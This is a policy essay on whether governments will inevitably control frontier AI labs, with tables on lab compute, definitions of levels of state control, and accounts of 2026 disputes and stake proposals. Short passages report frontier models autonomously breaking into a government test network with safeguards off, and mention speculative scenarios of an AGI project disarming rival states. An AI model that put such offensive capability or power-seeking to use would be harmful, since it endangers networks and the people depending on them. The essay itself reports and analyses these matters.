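# Whether Government Control of Advanced AI Is Inevitable, and Whether Nations or Individuals Can Have Independent Compute

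## Advanced AI, compute and who controls them today

Advanced artificial intelligence in 2026 mostly means large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are called frontier labs. Training and running AI models requires compute, meaning processing capacity and the hardware that supplies it. Few organisations own much compute, and fewer still can use it to train a frontier model. Governments now treat both the models and the hardware as matters of national security, and people disagree about who will control them a few years from now.

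### From a chip to a running model

A lab trains a model by feeding text and other data to a network, comparing its output with the output the lab wants, and adjusting the weights slightly so that the next attempt comes closer. After a very large number of these steps, the lab has a finished file of weights. Running that file to get answers is called inference. Training happens roughly once per model, but inference happens with every request, so the compute it uses grows with the number of users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference on one side and research and training on the other. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The cost of the final run alone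 is therefore far below the full cost of developing a frontier model.

Both training and inference consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which a chip can do in parallel. An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, and the best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Since chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit named after Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion uses each chip's top rated speed, so it only roughly reflects the chip's speed in practice.

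Accelerators come from a long chain of suppliers. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Google design the circuits. A fabrication plant, usually owned by another company, etches them into silicon. Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, as Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute. The processor also needs fast memory beside it, because it constantly fetches weights and sits idle when they arrive late. Server makers then assemble the parts, and an operator installs the servers in a data centre, a building full of networked machines with the cooling and electricity they need. Someone can then load a model's weights and begin to serve answers. A shortage at any stage delays every later stage.

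According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Over those two years, its computing capacity grew about seventeenfold, to some 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while its power use grew between nine and ten times. Each gigawatt therefore supported nearly twice as much computing capacity by the end of 2025.

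Control of advanced AI depends as much on what a lab does with the finished weights as on who owns the chips. Most American frontier labs keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and sell access to the model. The lab can then change the model or cut off a customer, and a government can order it to. Other labs publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own hardware. Once a lab releases the weights, it has no practical way to recall the copies.

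### What frontier models can do, and the argument over AGI

The frontier models of late 2026 can pursue a technical goal for many hours without human help, and governments worry most about their use for breaking into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than the network in its April test and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), AISI reported on 1 December that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's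 *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some conditions that made the attack easier: OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

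Officials had expected something like this. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence in computer security. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a statement that Satter (2026) covered in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*. Most of their advice was familiar, such as patching software promptly. The NCSC responded to the December test with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), though its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, added that the result did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

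None of this settles whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI here means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) uses a similar definition, AI that can carry out complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The question is hard to settle partly because it is unclear how much work counts as "most". Tests measure particular abilities, often narrow ones (the goal in Zero Energy was to recover a single administrator's password hash). There is no agreed rule for judging from test results whether a model is general, so two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

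The other difficulty is that forecasts of AGI rely on extrapolation. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated from the growth of computing power and model ability and judged AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Kannegieter replied that the projection rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. Models have improved enormously since then, so sceptics now need to base their case on today's systems. But governments need not wait for the argument to be settled. The Five Eyes warning was about one dangerous ability, and it would have been just as urgent if AGI were decades away.

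### Who owns the frontier

Five American developers led in compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of their compute have wide ranges, particularly for Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders cannot easily tell how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab and other business.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90% range | Whose hardware |
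|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company's |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, the parent of a rival lab. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* shows that Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that about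 three quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed itself. The others rely mainly on Nvidia. This concentration makes the big cloud companies very hard to do without. It also means that a government able to direct these five firms could reach most of the world's AI compute without going through an AI lab.

Newcomers also have to catch up with companies whose spending is rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the large cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

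China is the other centre. Its developers include technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them release the weights of their best models, which has made the models popular worldwide, including in the United States, but has brought in little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. They also have far less compute, though estimates of the gap vary widely. Song and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, a ratio of five to one, while 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at sixteen to one.

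Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier also vary. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models lag by six and a half months across dozens of tests.

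The gap may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests it could reach nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms in Asian data centres and American labs have got better at blocking distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scores 65. Three to nine months is a reasonable summary of the gap. Anyone hoping to run AI without a frontier lab's permission would be roughly that far behind, provided they have hardware that can run the model at all.

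### Where the two questions came from

The best-known argument that governments will take control of advanced AI is Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) from Chinese espionage, and that no democracy would leave such a weapon under the sole command of a chief executive. He expected Washington to move late and clumsily and then very fast, as it did with the atomic bomb and Covid. OpenAI had fired him in April 2024 over what it regarded as a leak and he describes as a request for outside feedback on a safety document. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so his finances as well as his argument depended on rapid progress.

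Aschenbrenner called his forecast descriptive, and wrote that the project was inevitable but would not necessarily be good. The forecast didn't require literal nationalization, in which the state takes ownership and command of the companies. He thought a looser arrangement was more likely, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the labs merging more or less "voluntarily". That makes the forecast more believable but harder to test. He largely dismissed open weights as an alternative, and expected open models to trail the frontier by a couple of years. They trail by months, which leaves more room for independent users than he expected.

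At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said, according to TechCentral's *Nations must build sovereign AI infrastructure* (2024). He gave economic and cultural reasons. A country's language and history would go into its models, so the country should build the infrastructure and train a model on its own data, which he described as neither very costly nor very hard. Brian Caulfield's post on the company blog, *NVIDIA CEO*, called this "sovereign AI"; Nvidia has since changed the wording to "AI adapted for each country". Nvidia already dominated the market for high-end AI chips, and a government that took Huang's advice would very probably have become its customer. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but a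 country that gets its chips from a single foreign supplier still depends on that supplier.

For two years these were mostly separate conversations. Early in 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought nationalization into public debate. Anthropic refused to sign a contract that did not explicitly ban mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The administration said it was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman, taking questions online on 28 February, said he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory".

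Days later Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, was blunter, telling a technology conference that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also refused the military, the result would be "nationalization of our technology". He predicted that left and right would turn on the industry together. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, notes that Palantir's own products relied on Anthropic's models, so Karp had a stake in the dispute. In his scenario, unlike Aschenbrenner's, unemployment and public anger lead to state control, which could happen without superintelligence. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in Futurism, wondered whether the Pentagon dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. By July Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, was arguing that outright seizure of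 the labs was unlikely in most democracies, but that nationalization had already begun more quietly, through equity stakes, procurement and the allocation of compute.

The first question is whether government control of advanced AI is inevitable as the technology approaches AGI. The second is whether a nation or a private person can have compute independence, meaning the ability to keep using the compute they need when outside suppliers or governments refuse to help.

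People link the two questions because an answer to one seems to tell them what to do about the other. If the state is going to decide who may use the best models, it seems wise to buy the hardware before it does. A nation is usually worried about a foreign government. Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* describes a concrete case from June 2026, when Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. A private person is more likely to be worried about their own government, which can pass laws about a home computer as readily as about a data centre. In either case, the plan works only if the hardware stays useful without new chips and newer weights from outside, and if owning it puts it beyond the reach of the government its owner fears.

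## What counts as government control, and what would make it inevitable

People who disagree about whether governments will take control of advanced AI may mean different things by "control", such as officials running a lab or just requiring it to file a form. The difference matters to anyone thinking of buying hardware as a precaution, because a filing requirement takes nothing away from the lab's customers.

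### Four levels of control

US law already has a usable definition of control, although officials wrote it to judge whether a foreign investor would control an American company. The current rule, *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines control as "the power, direct or indirect, whether or not exercised" to decide important matters affecting a company. An investor can get that power through votes, a board seat, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement. An older edition from the government's printing office (GPO, 2011) gives the example of a partnership in which two investors own 49% each and a third owns 2%. If the 2% partner alone decides the important matters, only that partner has control. If the other two can veto major investments and choose who sits on certain boards, all three have control.

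The same approach works for a government and a frontier lab, except that it is more useful to count only the decisions that officials can make now, without a new statute, and can expect the lab to obey. A legislature could pass a law next year to seize any company on its territory. If this unused power counted as control, every state would already control every lab within its borders, and the forecast would be true before anything had happened. The decisions that count fall into four levels.

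| Level of control | What the state can decide | Tools that could give it this power |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | What a lab must tell it, and when | Reports on large training runs, disclosure of computing clusters, inspectors on site |
| Permission | Whether a training run or a release goes ahead | Development licences, approval before release, limits on publishing weights |
| Operational direction | What the models are used for, and who gets capacity | Orders that put government work first, central allocation of compute |
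| Ownership | Anything an owner in command can decide, including who runs the lab | A majority of voting shares, a full buyout |

Governments needn't adopt these levels of control in this order. A government could direct a lab's military work and have no say over its consumer products. Control can also cover one lab or all of them, and it can apply only to the state's own use of a model or to everyone's. A forecast that "the government will control AI" doesn't specify any of this, which is one reason it is hard to prove wrong.

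### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization means that the state increases its control through many policy tools without taking ownership. People who use the term usually offer it as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's single government project. For example, a government worried about espionage can require security clearances and inspect data centres without buying the company. If those measures aren't enough, it adds another requirement. It would nationalize outright only if every combination of lesser tools had failed.

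Some tools put officials inside the company. A lab might have permanent government liaisons, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, or a joint management committee modelled on the War Industries Board of the First World War. Other tools restrict what the company may do. Officials can license large training runs, vet customers, forbid particular uses or cap the compute that one project may have. Security rules give officials more control than they appear to, since clearances determine who may work at a lab and classification determines what its researchers may publish. The financial tools range from a minority stake, through a golden share (a special share that carries a veto), to a majority holding like the one the US government took in General Motors in 2009.

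The term "soft nationalization" is too broad. The usual lists of tools include one-off government contracts and duties to report incidents, but hardly anyone would call a company partly nationalized because of these. Banks and drug makers have been subject to far more government involvement. The label can also lead people who would otherwise accept a modest proposal, such as incident reporting, to oppose it as a step towards a state takeover. The term is a reasonable name for an accumulation of government powers over time, but judging how far that has gone still requires knowing which decisions the state can make.

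The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in mid-2026, arranges similar tools in a sequence for the United States. Officials first seek visibility by requiring reports, model testing and disclosure of computing clusters. They then set conditions on training runs, particular users and the release of weights. The third stage is operational integration, in which labs do classified development, depend on defence contracts and let the government direct part of their capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if those stages don't satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

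The article names four things that could speed this up. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology or automated research. Regulators might learn of a major training run too late, or find that they cannot evaluate it independently. The military might come to depend on the models and demand guaranteed access. Or there might be a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

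The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will stop short of owning the labs, which will instead resemble defence contractors: private companies with security clearances, reporting duties and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. It argues that the real contest is over who holds the weights, who authorises a release and who gets access. A company that hosts a model can also influence its release. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm when Washington restricted an Anthropic model in June 2026. Only the early stages of the sequence have begun, and the order of the later ones is a forecast.

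### Regulation, purchasing and shareholding

Ordinary regulation sets rules in advance and leaves each decision to the company, which answers to a court if it breaks them. A law that made labs liable for harm could cost them billions, but they would still decide whether to release a particular model. Under a licensing scheme, an official reviews the model and approves or refuses its release. People call both regulation, but only licensing gives the state control at the level of permission. Visibility is a borderline case, since a duty to report is a very ordinary rule. It still belongs among the levels because officials can't sensibly use any other power over a model they have never heard of.

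A government can also be a very large customer, which lets it ask for almost anything. If a lab refuses and loses only the contract, the government is acting as a customer. If the lab also loses other customers or its permission to export, the government is using powers that no ordinary buyer has.

A government stake in a company may or may not give it control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for roughly a tenth of the company. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel's description of the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. Around the same time, the administration demanded a golden share in US Steel and the right to name a board member as conditions of approving its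 merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The golden share carries a veto over company decisions, according to Fortune (2025). Under the definition above, that veto gives the government control over those decisions, while the Intel holding doesn't give it control even though it is worth far more.

The distinction between owning shares in a company and controlling it has become more important as the US government has acquired more holdings. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals in President Trump's second term that involve shares or warrants (rights that may later become shares), at a cost of around $30 billion. If owning any shares counted as control, the government would already control a good part of the American minerals and quantum-computing industries.

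Informal influence is harder to rule out. OPB reported that some analysts wondered whether companies hoping to please the president would order more Intel chips. Fortune quoted Trump as saying that Intel's chief executive "walked in wanting to keep his job". But that conversation took place before the government owned any shares, so whatever power Trump had over the chief executive came from the presidency and didn't depend on the deal.

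### Three hard cases

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. Under the proposal, other American labs would give similar stakes, and a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund would hold the shares. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress. By about the start of October nothing had been agreed, and Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

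If the state's shares carry no votes and come on Intel's terms, it has none of the four levels of control, not even visibility, because it has no information rights. The foreign-investment rules have treated small holdings similarly. Under an earlier version, as summarized by the law firm Jackson Kelly, an investor with 10% or less of the votes did not have control if the holding was purely for passive investment. A small stake bought to influence the company would not have qualified for this exception.

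Kalash counts equity stakes among the ways nationalization begins, but he also thinks a stake could weaken the state's control, because a government that profits from a lab may investigate it less aggressively and hesitate to break it up. He would put the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and cap or suspend their votes. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*, expected other countries to ask for similar stakes as a condition of market access. Such a demand can matter more than the shares themselves, because a country that can shut a lab out of its market already has control at the level of permission, at least over sales there.

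The second case is a voluntary agreement that no lab dares refuse. On 29 September 2026, five AI developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

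Even if the companies felt they had no choice about signing, these four commitments give the state no decision to make, and the auditors report to the company's own board. The same pressure could produce government control if the commitments did give the state decisions to make. The Cairo Review describes reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models and constant consultation about launches. If the government would punish a lab for withholding access, it can in practice see the lab's models, whatever the law calls the arrangement. In June OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, which looks much like needing permission. Outsiders cannot be sure, because a lab would behave the same way whether it agreed out of fear or because it found the request reasonable. The government's response to a lab that refused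 would be better evidence.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was such an event. They disagreed over whether the military could put a model it had bought to "all lawful uses", or whether the company could rule some of them out. On its own, a contract with those words gives the government operational direction only over its own use of the model. A lab that is free to decline the contract is only making a sale, but the sale is riskier than it looks because the government has a large say in what is lawful. Congress can change the law and government lawyers can reinterpret it, so a lab that signs has agreed to uses it can't yet foresee. If the government answers a refusal with penalties outside the contract, as it did by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it is trying to get operational direction by coercion. It succeeds if the lab, or the next lab to receive the same demand, gives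 way.

### Four readings of "inevitable"

The strongest claim is that government control of advanced AI will come whatever anyone does. One realistic way of preventing it would refute this claim, and few political forecasts could meet that standard.

The conditional reading is the more modest claim that once AI has a stated capability, government control at a stated level is nearly certain. It leaves open when the capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, but the capability must be one that people can recognise. "AGI" is a poor choice because there is no agreed test for it. "Can break into a well-defended company network without human help" would be much better.

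On the robust reading, the outcome would be the same under a different leader, under different laws or in a different country. Let *C* be control at some level and *A* the capability. On the conditional reading, *P(C | A)* is close to 1. On the robust reading, *P(C | A, x)* is close to 1 for every plausible combination *x* of leader, laws and country. If 19 of 20 equally likely administrations would claim the power to stop a release, control is 95% likely, but electing the twentieth would prevent it. Many people who call an outcome inevitable have shown at most that it is likely on average.

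Under the ratchet reading, once government control begins, governments may loosen it for a while, but the loosening never lasts. This is testable only if someone states beforehand how long a reversal must last to count. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump's own order created a voluntary route for labs to give officials early access to new models. One could say that control returned after 17 months, but because the new route is voluntary, one could equally say that the reversal has lasted.

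### What competition forces on states

Many claims of inevitability rest on some form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. In the 1970s, writers such as Langdon Winner described technology as having a kind of autonomy. Later historians and sociologists, known as social constructivists, studied how particular inventions developed and found disputes, rival designs and dead ends. They concluded that neither the bicycle nor the aeroplane had been bound to turn out as it did.

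Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later led work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, noticed that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find choice, while scholars who study centuries tend to find patterns that no one chose. He thinks both can be right. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a new technology opens a door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". At first each society can ignore the technology or use it as it likes. Once one society uses it to gain wealth or military strength, its rivals must follow or lose resources to that society. Over time, the ways of living that survive are the ones that compete well, even if the people living that way would have preferred something else.

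His main example is Japan. As Dafoe tells it, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and for some 200 years Japan lived largely without them. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could from the West. The Japanese had made a real choice, but it lasted only as long as stronger powers left them alone. (Being an island helped.)

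This is a good argument that states will adopt AI, but a weaker one that they will command the labs. Competition favours whichever arrangement performs best, and that could be a loosely supervised private industry. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers. If that is right, competition would put the government that took the most control at a disadvantage. The case for state command therefore depends on whether it makes a lab stronger or weaker, which Dafoe's mechanism doesn't settle.

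The mechanism also doesn't determine when a state will give in, since Japan held out for two centuries. Governments can move faster than that, because officials can imagine losing to a rival and act beforehand. Dafoe compares this to engineers testing a wing in a wind tunnel rather than crashing a series of planes. This foresight brings the pressure forward by decades, but it also makes the result depend on what the officials imagine. A president who thinks a rival will win by seizing its own labs will act differently from one who thinks the seizure will ruin them.

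### Testing the claim

If progress stalled at the level of late 2026, the conditional reading could never be shown wrong, because no one would find out whether it holds for stronger systems. The unconditional reading would be harder to defend for ownership, because a government that had not seized the labs over these models would have little new reason to do so later, unless unemployment and public anger gave it one, as Karp predicted. The unconditional reading would probably still hold for visibility, because models that can already break into hardened networks give officials enough reason to want reports.

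Suppose a dangerous capability appears first in an open-weight model. The government can see it, but requiring permission to release the model won't help once thousands of people have copied it. Officials could still block the next release at home, or try to control the people who run the model and the chips they use. That might well count as control of AI, but it shouldn't count as a correct prediction that the government would control a lab. This scenario is plausible because open models trail the frontier by three to nine months. With that gap, stopping an American lab from releasing a model delays the spread of its abilities by less than a year, and The Cairo Review warns that unpredictable restrictions on American models make Chinese open-weight ones more attractive.

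Government control could also come too late. If a lab goes from an ordinary model to the stated capability in three months and tells no one, a government that takes six months to notice, argue and draft an order cannot stop the training run, and perhaps cannot stop the release either. Discovering the truth late might frighten officials into a sudden takeover, which is why loss of visibility is among the triggers for tougher control. Or the lab's system might by then be so useful to the state, or so widely used, that officials settle for a promise to do better. The conditional reading therefore needs a deadline as well as a capability, because "nearly certain within a month" and "nearly certain within five years" are very different claims.

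The belief in inevitability could itself bring about the controls. Officials who expect to need a power start drafting it. Executives who expect to lose some independence offer early access or shares in the hope of better terms. The Cairo Review describes a version of this in which the heads of labs compare AI with nuclear weapons, and so give governments a reason for exceptional authority over the labs. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects the comparison, though he has a commercial interest in selling chips. Dotson (2015), who studied how citizens come to think of certain technologies as unavoidable, notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. If belief in inevitability causes the controls, the forecast comes true but the robust reading is still false, because leaders who believed something else would have acted differently. Dafoe answers critics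 who say AGI is not foreordained by arguing that people who want to change history need to know where they will meet structural resistance, so that they can spend their effort elsewhere. That is fair, but it only helps if they can tell real pressure from a widely shared expectation, and the two may feel the same from inside a government.

These cases weaken the claim of inevitability least when control means only visibility, where the government is told what labs are doing. Asking for information takes little effort and doesn't commit officials to any further action, and the leading labs already provide some of it voluntarily. A fast and secretive lab could delay visibility, but once its work was discovered, almost any government would demand reports from then on. The claim that this kind of control will come is therefore close to trivial, and it gives nobody a reason to buy chips.

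Permission is a much more open question, because it requires a government to hold back a product that a foreign rival, or anyone who has downloaded a similar model, may offer anyway. Operational direction depends on how badly the state wants something that the labs refuse to sell, which can change with a war or an election. Ownership is the hardest to defend as inevitable. A state that already gets reports, can stop releases and can put its own work first would gain few new decisions by buying the company, and it would face disputes over compensation, liability and the constitution. Showing that ownership is unavoidable would require naming a decision that the state will need to make and can't get in any other way. Aschenbrenner's candidate was command of a superintelligence, but he expected something looser than nationalization to be enough.

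## The argument that control grows with capability

The case for expecting more state control is that more capable AI gives a government more to fear and more to gain, so the government will want a bigger say in who builds it and what they do with it. Aschenbrenner's forecast rests on a version of this argument. In full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Sufficiently capable AI affects whether a state survives.
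2. Governments will recognise this in time to act.
3. They will then want to make the decisions about AI, and information alone won't satisfy them.
4. They have the means to take those decisions away from the labs.
5. Neither weaker measures nor the costs of control will stop them.

If all five premises are true, governments will take control at least at the level of permission, where officials decide whether a training run or a release goes ahead. The argument needs every premise, so it can't be more certain than the least certain one. Even if it fails, governments could still take control for another reason, such as public anger over jobs.

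### AI and the survival of the state

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He also described how the head of a private lab could become powerful enough to overthrow the government. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, considers whether the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government. If AI quickly began to improve itself, that project might automate nearly the whole economy and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Forethought calls this speculative, and says it depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts and how few groups control it.

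*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that AI will be essential to war, but objects that electricity, steel and computing were too, and they stayed mostly in private hands. A government can buy such things on the open market and keep only the last few steps of making a weapon secret. For example, anyone can buy electricity, but building a B-2 bomber also takes particular engineers and blueprints.

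So it matters whether a model is more like electricity or a finished weapon. In 2024 the comparison with electricity was a good one. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% on its own and 14–23% with a scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan and use tools. An army could have bought the model from anyone and kept its own scaffold and data secret. The comparison is weaker now, because the models that broke into AISI's simulated network built their own tools. In a comment thread on *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, one reader added that scaffolds are easy to build, since a few engineers at his start-up had built a good one in a few months. A rival would struggle to reproduce the chips, the training cluster and the weights, though it can steal the weights.

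A better objection is that a capability can take years to turn into power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. By the same reasoning, an army has to test new weapons, buy them and train with them before they make anyone's arsenal obsolete.

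This is a good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's dates. It applies less to hacking, because an attacker needs no factory and very few people. The premise is already true of a few dangerous abilities, and those are enough to make a government want some control over releases. Only the case for commanding or owning the labs depends on the claim about whole arsenals.

### Whether governments will notice in time

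Aschenbrenner expected the government to respond late but suddenly, as it did to Covid. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, would push Washington to act in the same way. This has more or less happened in computer security, as the Five Eyes warning shows.

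However, noticing is of little use to a government that can't act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that Congress can take several years to pass a law. He thinks that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. His own lobbying supports his point about delay. He called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and eleven weeks later there were no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

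But a president can move much faster than Congress. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic disabled the two models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. However, a president can act only on a model he has heard about, and labs use their strongest models internally before anyone else sees them. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely.

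One commenter in the thread worried that the first convincing warning might come too late. By then the methods, base models and chips could be so widespread that everyone would have the same abilities within a year, even if the government shut down the first lab to develop them. The commenter also described a slower sequence, in which AI learns to do many ordinary jobs long before it can do AI research. The economic shock would alert governments, giving them years to bring the large computing clusters under control.

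So far, events look more like the slower sequence. By June 2026, according to Amodei, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. But when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That may not last long, since Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Governments have noticed the hacking, but they are much more likely to miss a sudden advance in automated research, because it would happen inside a lab.

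### Information or decisions

The Trump administration knows that AI matters to national security, yet it has declined to take charge of most of the decisions it could have claimed. Its June order rejected licensing and approval before release. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's latest proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big labs can afford and start-ups can't. A government that trusts markets and fears falling behind its rivals can believe AI is vital and conclude that it should interfere less.

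The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in March 2026 that a state cannot tolerate a private rival for power. Thompson, quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2026), points out that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If a private company had developed such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. Even a government that strongly favors markets could reach this conclusion. The Cairo Review likewise expects a state to respond more harshly to a company's veto once the company's model becomes indispensable.

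The administration's record fits both arguments. It opposes licensing in general, but it cut off Anthropic's foreign users when one model alarmed it. Officials' general views on regulation are a poor predictor of what they will do when a model alarms them.

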